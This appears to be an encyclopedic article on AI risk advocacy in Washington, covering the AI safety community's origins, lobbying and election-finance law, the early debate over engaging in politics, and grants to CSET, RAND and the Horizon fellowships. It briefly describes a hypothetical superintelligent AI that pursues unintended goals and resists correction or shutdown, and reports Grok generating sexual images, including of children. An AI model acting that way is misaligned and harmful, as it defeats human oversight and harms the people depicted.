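# AI risk advocacy and the politics of AI in Washington, from online forums to the 2026 elections

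## Who the advocates are and how influence works in Washington

AI risk advocacy is the effort to persuade governments to guard against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In the United States, it grew out of a small online community whose members mostly avoided politics, which they considered a poor use of time and money. By the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won back Congress, advocates had lobbying groups and allies in both parties, and money from the AI industry was funding campaigns on both sides of the regulation debate.

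The AI safety community, as members and outsiders both call it, consists of the researchers, donors and activists whose main concern is catastrophe or loss of human control from advanced AI. It has no membership list, and in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, the law professor Frazier (2024) compared belonging to it with being a progressive or a conservative, which is a matter of shared concerns. Many members came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that took shape at Oxford in the 2010s and seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Effective altruist donors supplied much of the early funding for AI safety.

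These advocates fear that humans could lose control of superintelligence, the industry's term for systems that outperform humans at nearly all mental work. Several companies are trying to build such systems. Developers train them rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully check what the training has produced. A system that pursued something its makers never intended, and that was better than they are at planning and at breaking into computers, might be impossible to correct or switch off. The advocates speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many also worry that people would deliberately use AI to do great damage, for example by making a biological weapon.

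Some of those building the technology share the worry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the race for superintelligence to Russian roulette. These are informed judgements, but nobody can measure the odds. Frazier pointed out that people also foresaw ruin from the printing press, radio and television, and thought it an open question whether later generations would honour the AI safety community or laugh at it. In May 2024 he also doubted that the community had much influence, since a public letter calling for a pause in AI development had made headlines without slowing development.

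Many people who want rules on AI don't share this fear or haven't given it much thought. Child-safety groups object to chatbots that form intimate relationships with teenagers and to tools that produce sexual images of real people. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated such images in bulk, some of them of children. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) credits the episode with renewed pressure on lawmakers. Unions worry about lost jobs and about software that monitors workers. Civil-rights organisations worry about automated decisions on hiring, loans or policing that treat some groups worse than others. People who live near the data centres that run AI models complain about their electricity bills.

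These other causes have often had an easier time in Washington. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, and act on intellectual property, censorship and education. The Associated Press's list of the framework's aims does not include preventing loss of human control. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), a selective list, includes only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent. Groups with more immediate and familiar concerns are possible partners for the AI safety community, but they may settle for laws that do not address extinction risk.

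### Channels of influence

People who want to change federal policy can advise, supply staff, lobby, campaign in public or spend money on elections.

Expert advice is the quietest of these. Congressional committees invite witnesses to speak and answer questions at hearings, and between hearings committee staff ask specialists for private briefings. Demand has grown quickly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports 5 AI witnesses at congressional hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry supplied 37% of the 2025 witnesses, more than any other group, and universities supplied 15%. An academic with a warning therefore competes for legislators' attention with companies that have more people to send, and legislators face no penalty for ignoring advice.

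A funded fellow is a specialist whom an outside organisation pays to work in a legislator's office or for a committee, typically for about a year. These offices are small, and few have anyone trained in machine learning, so a fellow may well write the memo or draft clause that everyone else works from. The fellow answers to the office and does not lobby it, but critics say the funder still chooses what kind of expert works there.

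Lobbying means pressing for a decision on legislation. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, distinguishes direct lobbying, where a group contacts officials itself, from grassroots lobbying, where it urges the public to contact them. Federal law requires people who lobby for pay, above certain thresholds, to register and regularly report their clients and the subjects they raise. Much of what clients pay for is knowledge of which staff member is drafting which text and when that text will close to changes.

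Public campaigns try to get constituents to raise an issue with their legislators. They use advertisements, petitions, rallies and calls to offices, and much of this counts as grassroots lobbying under tax law. In December 2026, a group named Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign for a halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Associated Press reported that the group modeled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Such campaigns are expensive and work only if enough people come to care about the issue.

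Election spending is the most direct form of influence because it affects whether politicians keep their jobs. It can also sway legislators far beyond the races where the money is spent. They may avoid AI policy after seeing a colleague lose following heavy attack advertising, or take it up after seeing one win with outside help.

### What each type of organisation may do

A group's legal form determines which channels it can use. Donors to a charity, known as a 501(c)(3) after its section of the tax code, can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, the charity must stay out of election campaigns entirely, and lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its activities. That phrase has no exact meaning, so charities that want certainty can choose a numerical test. It allows them to spend on lobbying 20% of their first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the second, 10% of the third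 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million a year could put $250,000 into lobbying, including at most $62,500 for grassroots lobbying. Private foundations, which are charities funded by one or a few donors, cannot use this test and pay a 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure.

Some valuable political work falls outside these limits. According to Chung, testimony that a legislature officially requests does not generally count as lobbying, and nonpartisan research may not either. A charity can do as much of both as it can afford. This may partly explain why a community that relied on philanthropic money began by offering expert advice.

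Donors to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, cannot deduct their gifts, but the organisation has much more political freedom. It may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, and the federal tax agency (IRS) accepts lobbying as its primary activity. It may also campaign for and against candidates as long as that is not its primary activity, though it is unclear how much campaigning would make it so. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but dropped them after receiving a record number of public comments, and Congress has since denied it the money to write new ones. A 501(c)(4) usually keeps its donors private, and since 2020 it has reported the size of large gifts to the IRS without the donors' names.

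Super PACs exist to spend on elections. An ordinary political action committee (PAC) can take at most $5,000 a year from an individual and give at most $5,000 to a candidate per election. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), two court rulings in 2010 made super PACs possible. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend their own funds on independent election messages, reasoning that spending without a candidate's involvement does not corrupt the candidate. An appeals court then ruled in *SpeechNow* that the government could not cap contributions to groups that only do this kind of independent spending.

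A super PAC may accept unlimited contributions from individuals and companies, and spend without limit. The rules in the Federal Election Commission's (FEC) *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* bar foreign nationals, national banks and federal contractors from contributing. The ban on contractors matters in an industry that sells to the government. A super PAC may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that, in essence, the two sides may not discuss certain strategic information or timing. If they do, the advertisement counts as a contribution and is subject to the ordinary limits.

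| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | None; it only makes independent election expenditures |
| Election campaigning | Forbidden | Allowed, if not the primary activity | Its whole purpose, without coordination with candidates |
| Donors' names public? | No for public charities, yes for private foundations | Usually no | Yes |
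| Gifts tax-deductible? | Yes | Generally no | No |

The same donors can fund a charity that does research, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies on the findings and a super PAC that advertises for friendly candidates, provided each group follows the rules for its legal form. A super PAC must name its donors, but if one of them is a 501(c)(4), the public may see only that organisation's name, not who funded it.

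### How a bill becomes law, and where most of them stop

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The chamber refers it to the committee that handles the subject, and the committee's chair decides which of its many bills get attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). A bill that the chair favours may have a hearing and then a markup, where members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what comes to a vote. In the Senate, a single member can delay a bill by objecting to its quick consideration, and ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. Both chambers must pass identical text. The President can then veto it, and Congress seldom gets the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override a veto.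 A bill that hasn't completed this process by the end of the two-year Congress must be reintroduced.

Few bills become law. In the first fourteen and a half months of the Congress that opened in January 2025, members introduced 14,273 pieces of legislation and enacted 79, about one in 180, according to TribLive's reporting from the GovTrack database. Many bills that pass the House die in the Senate. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, tracked the House-passed bills that reached the Senate in three Congresses between 2017 and 2023, more than 700 in each. Between 56% and 61% died without any action in a Senate committee, and only 28% became law under their own name.

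A committee chair choosing among hundreds of bills has to consider which ones anyone will notice. This depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters or politicians compared with other issues. Support, by contrast, is which side people take. Suppose 80% of a district's 100,000 voters favour a rule requiring safety tests for AI models, but only 2% would let it decide their vote. A representative who ignores the rule mildly offends 80,000 people but risks at most 2,000 votes. If 30,000 voters in the district will decide based on the price of groceries, she has little reason to spend her week on AI, and even less if a well-funded company opposes the rule. She has more reason if a few hundred votes will settle her race, or if some event raises the 2% to 10%. She can't tell how many votes are at risk from a poll that measures only support for regulation.

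A proposal too obscure to pass alone can become law as part of a larger bill. Members of Congress try to attach unrelated provisions, known as riders, to bills that Congress must pass every year, or believes it must. They usually use the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the military. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), Congress had enacted one for 64 consecutive fiscal years, and the act for fiscal 2025 was 794 pages long. A legislator who dislikes a rider must accept it or vote against the whole defence bill. Roll Call's *NDAA a magnet for far-reaching amendments* (2022) found provisions on crack cocaine, rabies and the Grand Canyon in that year's House version.

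Volden and Wiseman found that, among Senate bills that got beyond the committee stage, the share becoming law inside other legislation rose from 7% to 18% over the three Congresses they studied, or from 36 bills to 102. They identified these bills by matching text, which takes some judgement, but the growth is large. AI provisions have also become law this way. In Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025), the head of a technology lobbying group called the defence act "the last train leaving the station in 2025" for members with AI bills. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* records that the act Congress then passed included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Riders are easy to lose, because a small group of negotiators reconciles the House and Senate versions and can strike out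 a provision without a separate vote on it. Advocates and companies therefore put much of their effort into reaching those negotiators in the closing weeks.

### Preemption

Most AI bills in Congress stall, while the states continue to legislate. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) counts 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. Much of the fight in Washington has therefore been over preemption, which means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, and Congress can choose how much state law to displace. It can set a minimum and let states require more, or set one national standard that no state may exceed. It can also stop states from enforcing their own rules while putting little or nothing in their place, as critics said of the moratorium on state AI laws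 that the Senate rejected in 2025. Companies that favour preemption argue that a patchwork of state rules is costly to follow and holds the country back against China. Opponents answer that Congress passes so little on AI that preemption might leave hardly any law in place. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone. President Trump's order of December 2025 relied in part on threats to states' federal funding, and governors and lawmakers in both parties objected. A year later, the Associated Press reported, members of Congress still had not agreed on whether federal AI rules should override state rules.

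## Online communities and the early case against politics, 2000 to 2022

The AI safety community grew out of an attempt to build superintelligence. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, the problem of designing a system far more capable than people that reliably acts for their benefit. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2023 its chief executive still introduced it to senators as a nonprofit that studies technical challenges (Bourgon, 2023, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*).

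Its early readers were few and mostly online. Yudkowsky (2001) drew the list of frequently asked questions in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* from years of discussion on mailing lists. From about 2006, the institute worked mostly on building a community of people who cared about existential risk and reasoning well. In 2009, Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, the forum where many of them gathered. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series on that site, discussed options such as raising awareness of safety concerns, forming a team to build Friendly AI, and finding ways to confine an advanced system.

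The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought these ideas to a much wider audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Large donors soon began funding work on AI safety. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, opened a three-year grant programme for AI safety research, funded mostly by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with close ties to effective altruism, also contributed. In May 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced that AI risk would be a major priority. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out his plan to fund technical research, independent policy analysis and fellowships. The plan did not include lobbying or public campaigns.

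### Why politics looked like a poor bet

MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, had doubted the value of politics from the start. In the policy chapter of his 2001 text, he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) and a plus sign beside "selective support".

Yudkowsky (2008) gave a fuller argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A majoritarian strategy needs the support of most people, or most voters, while a local one needs only a group with enough talent and money for a specific task. He argued that a political movement requires many people to devote their working lives to it, and that it depends on luck and on a public already willing to listen. He added that most movements fail, although history books focus on those that succeeded. He thought that raising a hundred million dollars,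 though hard, was easier than changing world politics. He concluded that local strategies were usually the most plausible.

The AI safety community had cultural reasons to avoid politics, as well as arguments against it. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* pointed out that people who work on AI safety and people who build AI tend to believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AI is the best tool for reaching it. Environmentalists and oil companies have no comparable shared goal. Members of the AI safety community also had friends at the AI companies, and few of them wanted to look like Luddites.

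In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which collected the objections she had heard to slowing AI down and answered many of them. She used "slowing down" broadly, to include laws, agreements among researchers, shifting money towards safer projects, and halting a type of work until someone could show it was safe. She argued that people had dismissed the whole subject too quickly, without claiming that any particular measure was wise. She also warned that she saw only her own corner of the community, and that people in Washington might be having different conversations.

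Several of these objections combine separate claims that need different evidence. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, predicted that regulation to slow research would fail because voters, politicians and companies all like technological progress. He also predicted that the attempt would be "massively counterproductive" because AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as their enemies. Others thought regulation might eventually be useful, but not for a long time.

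The three arguments also lead to different advice for donors. If politics cannot work, donors should spend nothing on it. If publicity would backfire, they can still pay for experts to advise officials quietly. If it is too early, they should train people for later. The community's choices before 2022 fit the last two arguments better than the first. Its first serious election campaign, Carrick Flynn's run for Congress in Oregon, came only in 2022.

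### The claim that politics cannot work

One version of this claim is that a campaign to slow AI is wasted effort because advanced AI promises enormous profits and benefits, and societies do not hold back technologies of that kind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had described scientists and their supporters as saying that if something is feasible, somebody will build it whatever policymakers do, though he apparently did not share this view.

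Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Worries about safety or ethics have also slowed human cloning, genetically modified food, nuclear power and geoengineering. Useful inventions can go undeveloped even without organised opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

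These cases show that profit does not always win, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that governments regard as a source of military power. Most countries have not built nuclear weapons, which are on Grace's list, but those that have built them accumulated thousands. Opponents of genetically modified food and human cloning also had an easier task because those industries were young and few voters depended on them.

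Yudkowsky thought restraint was futile for a different reason. In passages that Grace quotes, he argued that powerful chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the most careful developers stopped, they would therefore only delay the disaster, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

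Grace accepted that a delay might last only a couple of years but argued that it would still be worth a lot, because safety researchers would have more time. Relations between governments and public opinion could also change, sometimes very fast, as in February 2020 when people realised that a pandemic was coming. A year's delay would give the world eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny part of that would have to go to something useful. Its value depends on whether people make progress in that time. Yudkowsky had become very pessimistic about technical research by 2022, so he had less reason than most to value an extra year of it.

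The objection about persuasion was that a political solution was out of reach. Advocates had struggled to convince AI professors, who at least understood the technology, and any political solution would require convincing far more people who did not understand it.

Grace thought the first group was the harder one. She suspected that firm sceptics were concentrated in intellectual circles close to the AI safety community, where people had reputations at stake. She did not remember having trouble when she discussed the subject with drivers, her therapist or a make-up artist who had strong views about the dangers of AI. In surveys, the typical machine-learning researcher already put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. She also guessed, while admitting she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would slow AI development considerably.

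Chats with strangers are poor evidence, since people are often agreeable in conversation, and Grace was not very confident in this part of her case. She also noted that people who worried about AI did not seem to consider it the world's most pressing problem. In political terms, she had found signs of support but little sign of salience, so her experience leaves much of the objection unanswered. But it does count against the idea that only a highly educated elite can follow the argument. The open letters of 2023 would soon test that idea on a larger scale.

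Grace's most general complaint was that the community gave up on coordination problems much more readily than on technical ones. In her account, its members had proposed to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, and when outsiders called this ambitious, they answered that it was important and that they were very clever. They worked on it for a decade and a half and found it too hard. When someone then suggested stopping the dangerous AI instead, they objected that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and treated that objection as decisive. Grace wrote that if Yudkowsky had taken the same attitude to technical problems, he would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

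The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) wrote in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* that he thought an agreement with China on AI would be really hard to reach. When he said so to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than making superintelligence safe, and he conceded their point.

This is a good reply to people who reject politics only because it is difficult. It does not show that political work is the better investment, since one of two very hard projects can still have much better odds. It also does not answer the claim that political work does damage. A failed campaign may leave behind a bad law or a hostile industry, while failed technical research usually wastes only time.

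### The claim that politics would backfire

Alexander thought regulation could stop an industry, and noted that European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had effectively done so. He sketched a coalition for slowing AI, made up of unions, civil libertarians, conservatives hostile to the technology companies, and people worried about unfair algorithms. He mainly feared that pressure would slow the wrong developers.

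He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those most sensitive to criticism. In 2022 he thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which employed safety researchers and listened to the community's arguments. Facebook and others just behind them cared less. If the leaders slowed down, a less careful developer would build the technology a little later. He asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. American law could slow OpenAI and Facebook but not China.

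He had made up these dates and acknowledged that the answer depends on them. Thirty extra years might change safety research so much that even the sceptics would use it. The argument also relies on the leading companies staying more careful than their rivals as they near superintelligence, which nobody could verify in 2022.

Grace answered with simple game theory. In an ordinary arms race between two players, building weapons uses up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then changed the game so that if anyone builds, there is some chance that both players lose everything, a loss of 10 units each. The table shows one player's average result.

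| | No chance of ruin | 50% chance | Certain ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You alone build | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Your rival alone builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

With these payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of ruin is below 45% and never when it is above 90%. At 50%, each player does best by matching its rival, building if the rival builds (−6 is better than −10) and holding back if the rival holds back (0 is better than −1). Two players who can talk to each other and check what the other is doing therefore have a good chance of staying out of the race.

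Grace stressed that she had invented the numbers, but the result depends heavily on one of them. Her game treats everyone dying as no worse than one's own side losing, and the 5% to 10% risk that typical researchers gave would leave the players in an ordinary arms race. If ruin means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the risk below which building is always the better choice falls from 45% to about 8%. Whether AI developers are in an arms race thus depends on how likely they think disaster is and how much worse they consider it than defeat. A government that puts the risk near zero will race in either version, so advocates would still need to persuade it that the risk is higher.

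She also built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and each benefits from part of the other's safety work. In one example, AI that nobody had made safe had only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival put all its effort into speed, and half of a player's safety work carried over to the rival. The best strategy was still to go as slowly as possible, because helping the rival halfway to safety was worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. She also observed that if fear of China were all that kept the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down and expect agreement. These arguments don't show that a slowdown would work, but they undermine the common assumption that having a rival rules one out.

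Alexander also favored restraint because the community and the companies were on friendly terms. The companies paid for good safety research and gave safety researchers access to their latest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or mildly positive about safety, and the community hoped to recruit some of them. If the community tried to obstruct AI research, it might lose the companies' support and these potential recruits, and researchers might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Companies on good terms with the community might also agree to shared safety policies or help draft regulation. Alexander called the case for turning against them "pretty slim".

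Grace objected to calling such a campaign a betrayal. Many AI researchers took the danger seriously, and presumably none of them wanted to destroy the world, so a push for caution served their interests too. If companies might retaliate, advocates should say that they feared punishment, a practical concern that did not make advocacy disloyal. And if the friendship was too valuable to risk, people outside the community could campaign instead. That would work only if companies didn't blame the community anyway. Alexander's worry about losing access was reasonable in 2022, when safety researchers had few other sources of advanced models, but it also meant that the companies had leverage over their potential critics.

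Karnofsky was more worried about bad laws. He reasoned that people paid by donors to think about the misuse of AI have an incentive to draw attention to it, and that attention produces crude and exaggerated press coverage, as he believed it already had to some degree. The resulting alarm raises the risk of "premature and/or counterproductive regulation", which could slow the development of useful systems or drive research underground or abroad. AI researchers who opposed such rules might also refuse to discuss the risks. He concluded that donors should fund this kind of work only with care.

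His evidence was mostly personal judgement. By the time he wrote, Open Philanthropy had held 25 confidential conversations with AI researchers and students. It had sought out sceptics but found fewer strong sceptics than it expected, though some prominent researchers it suspected of being very sceptical had declined to talk. The conversations suggest that the field was not yet hostile in 2016, but they do not show how it would have reacted to a campaign for regulation.

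A related objection was that regulators do not understand advanced AI, partly because it does not exist yet, and so cannot write rules that produce the results they want. Grace thought this mattered little to someone who only wants AI to slow down. Ignorant regulators unintentionally slow things down every day, because obstructing a complicated activity takes far less understanding than making it run well.

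That reply would not have satisfied Karnofsky, who counted slower progress among the harms. He thought the AI systems of 2016 did a lot of good and posed few risks. Some people who share Grace's fears are not satisfied either. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a later forum post, argued that the aim is to prevent an existential catastrophe, and that rules that slow AI for other reasons can make it harder to interest policymakers in rules that would prevent one. Grace's argument works if the goal is delay of any kind, but a specific safeguard, such as a test for dangerous capabilities before release, requires regulators who know what they are doing.

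### The claim that it was too early

Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, but thought it could easily be more than a century away. Since the dangerous systems did not exist yet and nobody knew what form they would take, a law passed in 2016 would mostly restrict harmless systems. It made sense to develop expertise first and consider regulation later.

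He still saw reason to act. He wrote that 20 years counts as urgent for a philanthropist, because institutions and research fields take a long time to grow. He also thought AI risk had received enough publicity that premature regulation was a real possibility whether or not Open Philanthropy got involved. He was therefore interested in funding credible public analysis of whether and when governments should act, even if the analysts only argued against it for the foreseeable future. He didn't name a date or capability that would justify government action, but he wanted people to work out what the warning signs would be.

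The argument has lasted longer than those early estimates. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made a version of it recently in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Ball expects AI to matter enormously, but he thinks nobody yet knows enough about what form it will take or its economics to govern it, and that the wrong rules could lock society into a bad arrangement. His argument rests on uncertainty, so it does not depend on the technology being decades away.

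Grace had fewer objections to arguments about timing than to the others. One was that AI should advance quickly for now, because steady progress gives people time to adjust and makes it harder for one developer to leap ahead. Another was that safety research may be more productive with more advanced systems to study, so a delay would be more useful later. She thought these arguments were plausible but could also plausibly be wrong, and she knew of no analysis that settled them.

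This claim is hard to combine with Yudkowsky's argument from 2008. If a political movement takes decades to build, people who expect to need one must start long before the danger is obvious. They can get to know legislators and committee staff even if it is too early to pass a law. Karnofsky's plan for fellowships and policy analysis was a partial step towards this, but it left relations with voters and politicians for later. After 2022, donors and activists quarrelled over whether more of the money should have gone to advocacy instead of research.

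### The opposite regret

Other people in and around the community came to regret its warnings about powerful AI, fearing that its members had persuaded ambitious people to build it.

The history gives them some grounds. Alexander wrote that people who cared about safety started the best AI companies, and did so for safety reasons. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was an early proponent of AI safety and had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Musk and Sam Altman presented OpenAI as a way to keep AI from doing great harm, and Alexander thought its creation had probably started a race with DeepMind. Researchers who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic as a still more careful alternative. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the same writings that warned of doom had inspired Altman to found OpenAI. A former climate activist commenting on *Scott Alexander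 reacts to OpenAI's latest post* went further and said the community had "created the AGI [artificial general intelligence] race".

Technical work contributed as well. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj points to Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two early effective altruists who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also turned language models into products people wanted to use. Other effective altruists worked out early how predictably language models improve with scale, which made enormous training runs a less risky investment. Citing the journalist Karen Hao, henryaj adds that Amodei, while at OpenAI, pushed to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for a single language model, though many colleagues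 had doubts.

A race would probably have begun anyway. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) listed heavily funded AI laboratories started since 2010, including Google Brain, Facebook AI Research and Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley, all inside large companies with obvious commercial uses for AI. He quoted a prominent researcher's estimate that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the 1950s. Even henryaj concedes that nobody knows what would have happened without the effective altruists, though he doubts that anyone else was ready to spend millions on training language models. The community may well have brought the race forward by some years and influenced who led it, but the evidence does not show that it caused the race.

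The regret is also a weak argument against political advocacy. The warnings that moved the founders reached them through books, forums and friends, and the technical advances came from research. Lobbying for laws played no visible part. The founders' approach looks more like the local strategy Yudkowsky recommended in 2008, in which a small group with enough talent and money takes on the problem itself, although he was not recommending a commercial race. He thought a hundred million dollars would be easier to get than a change in world politics. In 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million, and Alexander reported that most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists convinced by its promise of safety.

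## Expert placement in government and a first election campaign, 2016 to 2023

In 2016, Karnofsky planned to fund policy analysis and fellowships but not lobbying. The plan's largest early result came in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET is a think tank that advises the US government on how new technologies, especially AI, affect national security.

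Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services and sat on a commission on AI that Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why the funder was paying for advice when it had no law to propose. Open Philanthropy expected officials to face growing demands to act on AI, but thought nobody in 2019 could foresee which details would make their decisions good or bad, so it wanted well-informed people advising them when the time came. It also believed national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, since a country can lead the world in a technology and still have a terrible accident with it, or enter an arms race that leaves everyone less safe.

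The funder was spending $55 million on CSET's advice to government, but it also worried that CSET would draw attention to AI and so cause "premature regulatory attention". Karnofsky had expressed the same fear three years earlier.

Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years that August, bringing its total grants to CSET to almost $102 million. By then CSET had quickly grown to more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. CSET said that the White House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had cited its research, and that former staff were working for the National Security Council and Congress. The citations show that officials read the work, but not that it changed what they did. The movement of staff into government may have mattered more, since those people stayed involved after any one report was forgotten.

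CSET's position also had a drawback for donors who feared a race. National security officials want to know what China is doing, and CSET's first stated goal was to assess technology in countries of interest to them. Such research can make officials more careful, but it can also give them reasons to speed up.

In 2022 Matheny became president of RAND, a much older research organisation that began by advising the US Air Force. Open Philanthropy continued to fund his work there. Most of the money Open Philanthropy gives away has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a second gift,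 of $10.5 million, that October.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch, over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | General support, over three years |
| January 2022 | Technology policy fellowship | $2.9 million | First group of 15 fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
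| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Policy training, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies |

These grants add up to about $121 million. The fellowship received the smallest share and caused the most trouble.

### How a funded fellow reaches a congressional office

Remco Zwetsloot was on the team that launched CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and helped hire staff. He noticed that think tanks usually hired policy specialists and taught them some AI, because people who understood the technology had no policy experience and were risky to hire. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship that would instead teach policy to people who understood the technology, and Zwetsloot ran it. After one round he turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

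Open Philanthropy issued the first call for applicants, offering full-time placements in Washington for 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term. Applicants did not need policy experience. Open Philanthropy put $2.87 million into the first group, or about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some host organisations and the cost of running the programme. Ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal departments and agencies, and two to the Senate. One of the Senate fellows joined the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus, and the other joined a Commerce subcommittee on space and science. The second group had 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a post on effective altruism's main online forum.

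Zwetsloot described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, learning who does what in Washington and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Horizon pays for the fellow to work for the host full-time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a health-insurance stipend, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept pay well below what technology companies offer because he wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

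The arrangement gives a congressional office with a small budget a full-time specialist at no charge. It predates Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s, and a programme called TechCongress places technologists there.

The House of Representatives restricts free staff because they are a kind of private gift to a legislator. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) treats donated labour like donated money, which members may not use to supplement their official budgets. It makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for the programme that sends them. In a 1990 letter, the committee also told members not to give fellows duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor.

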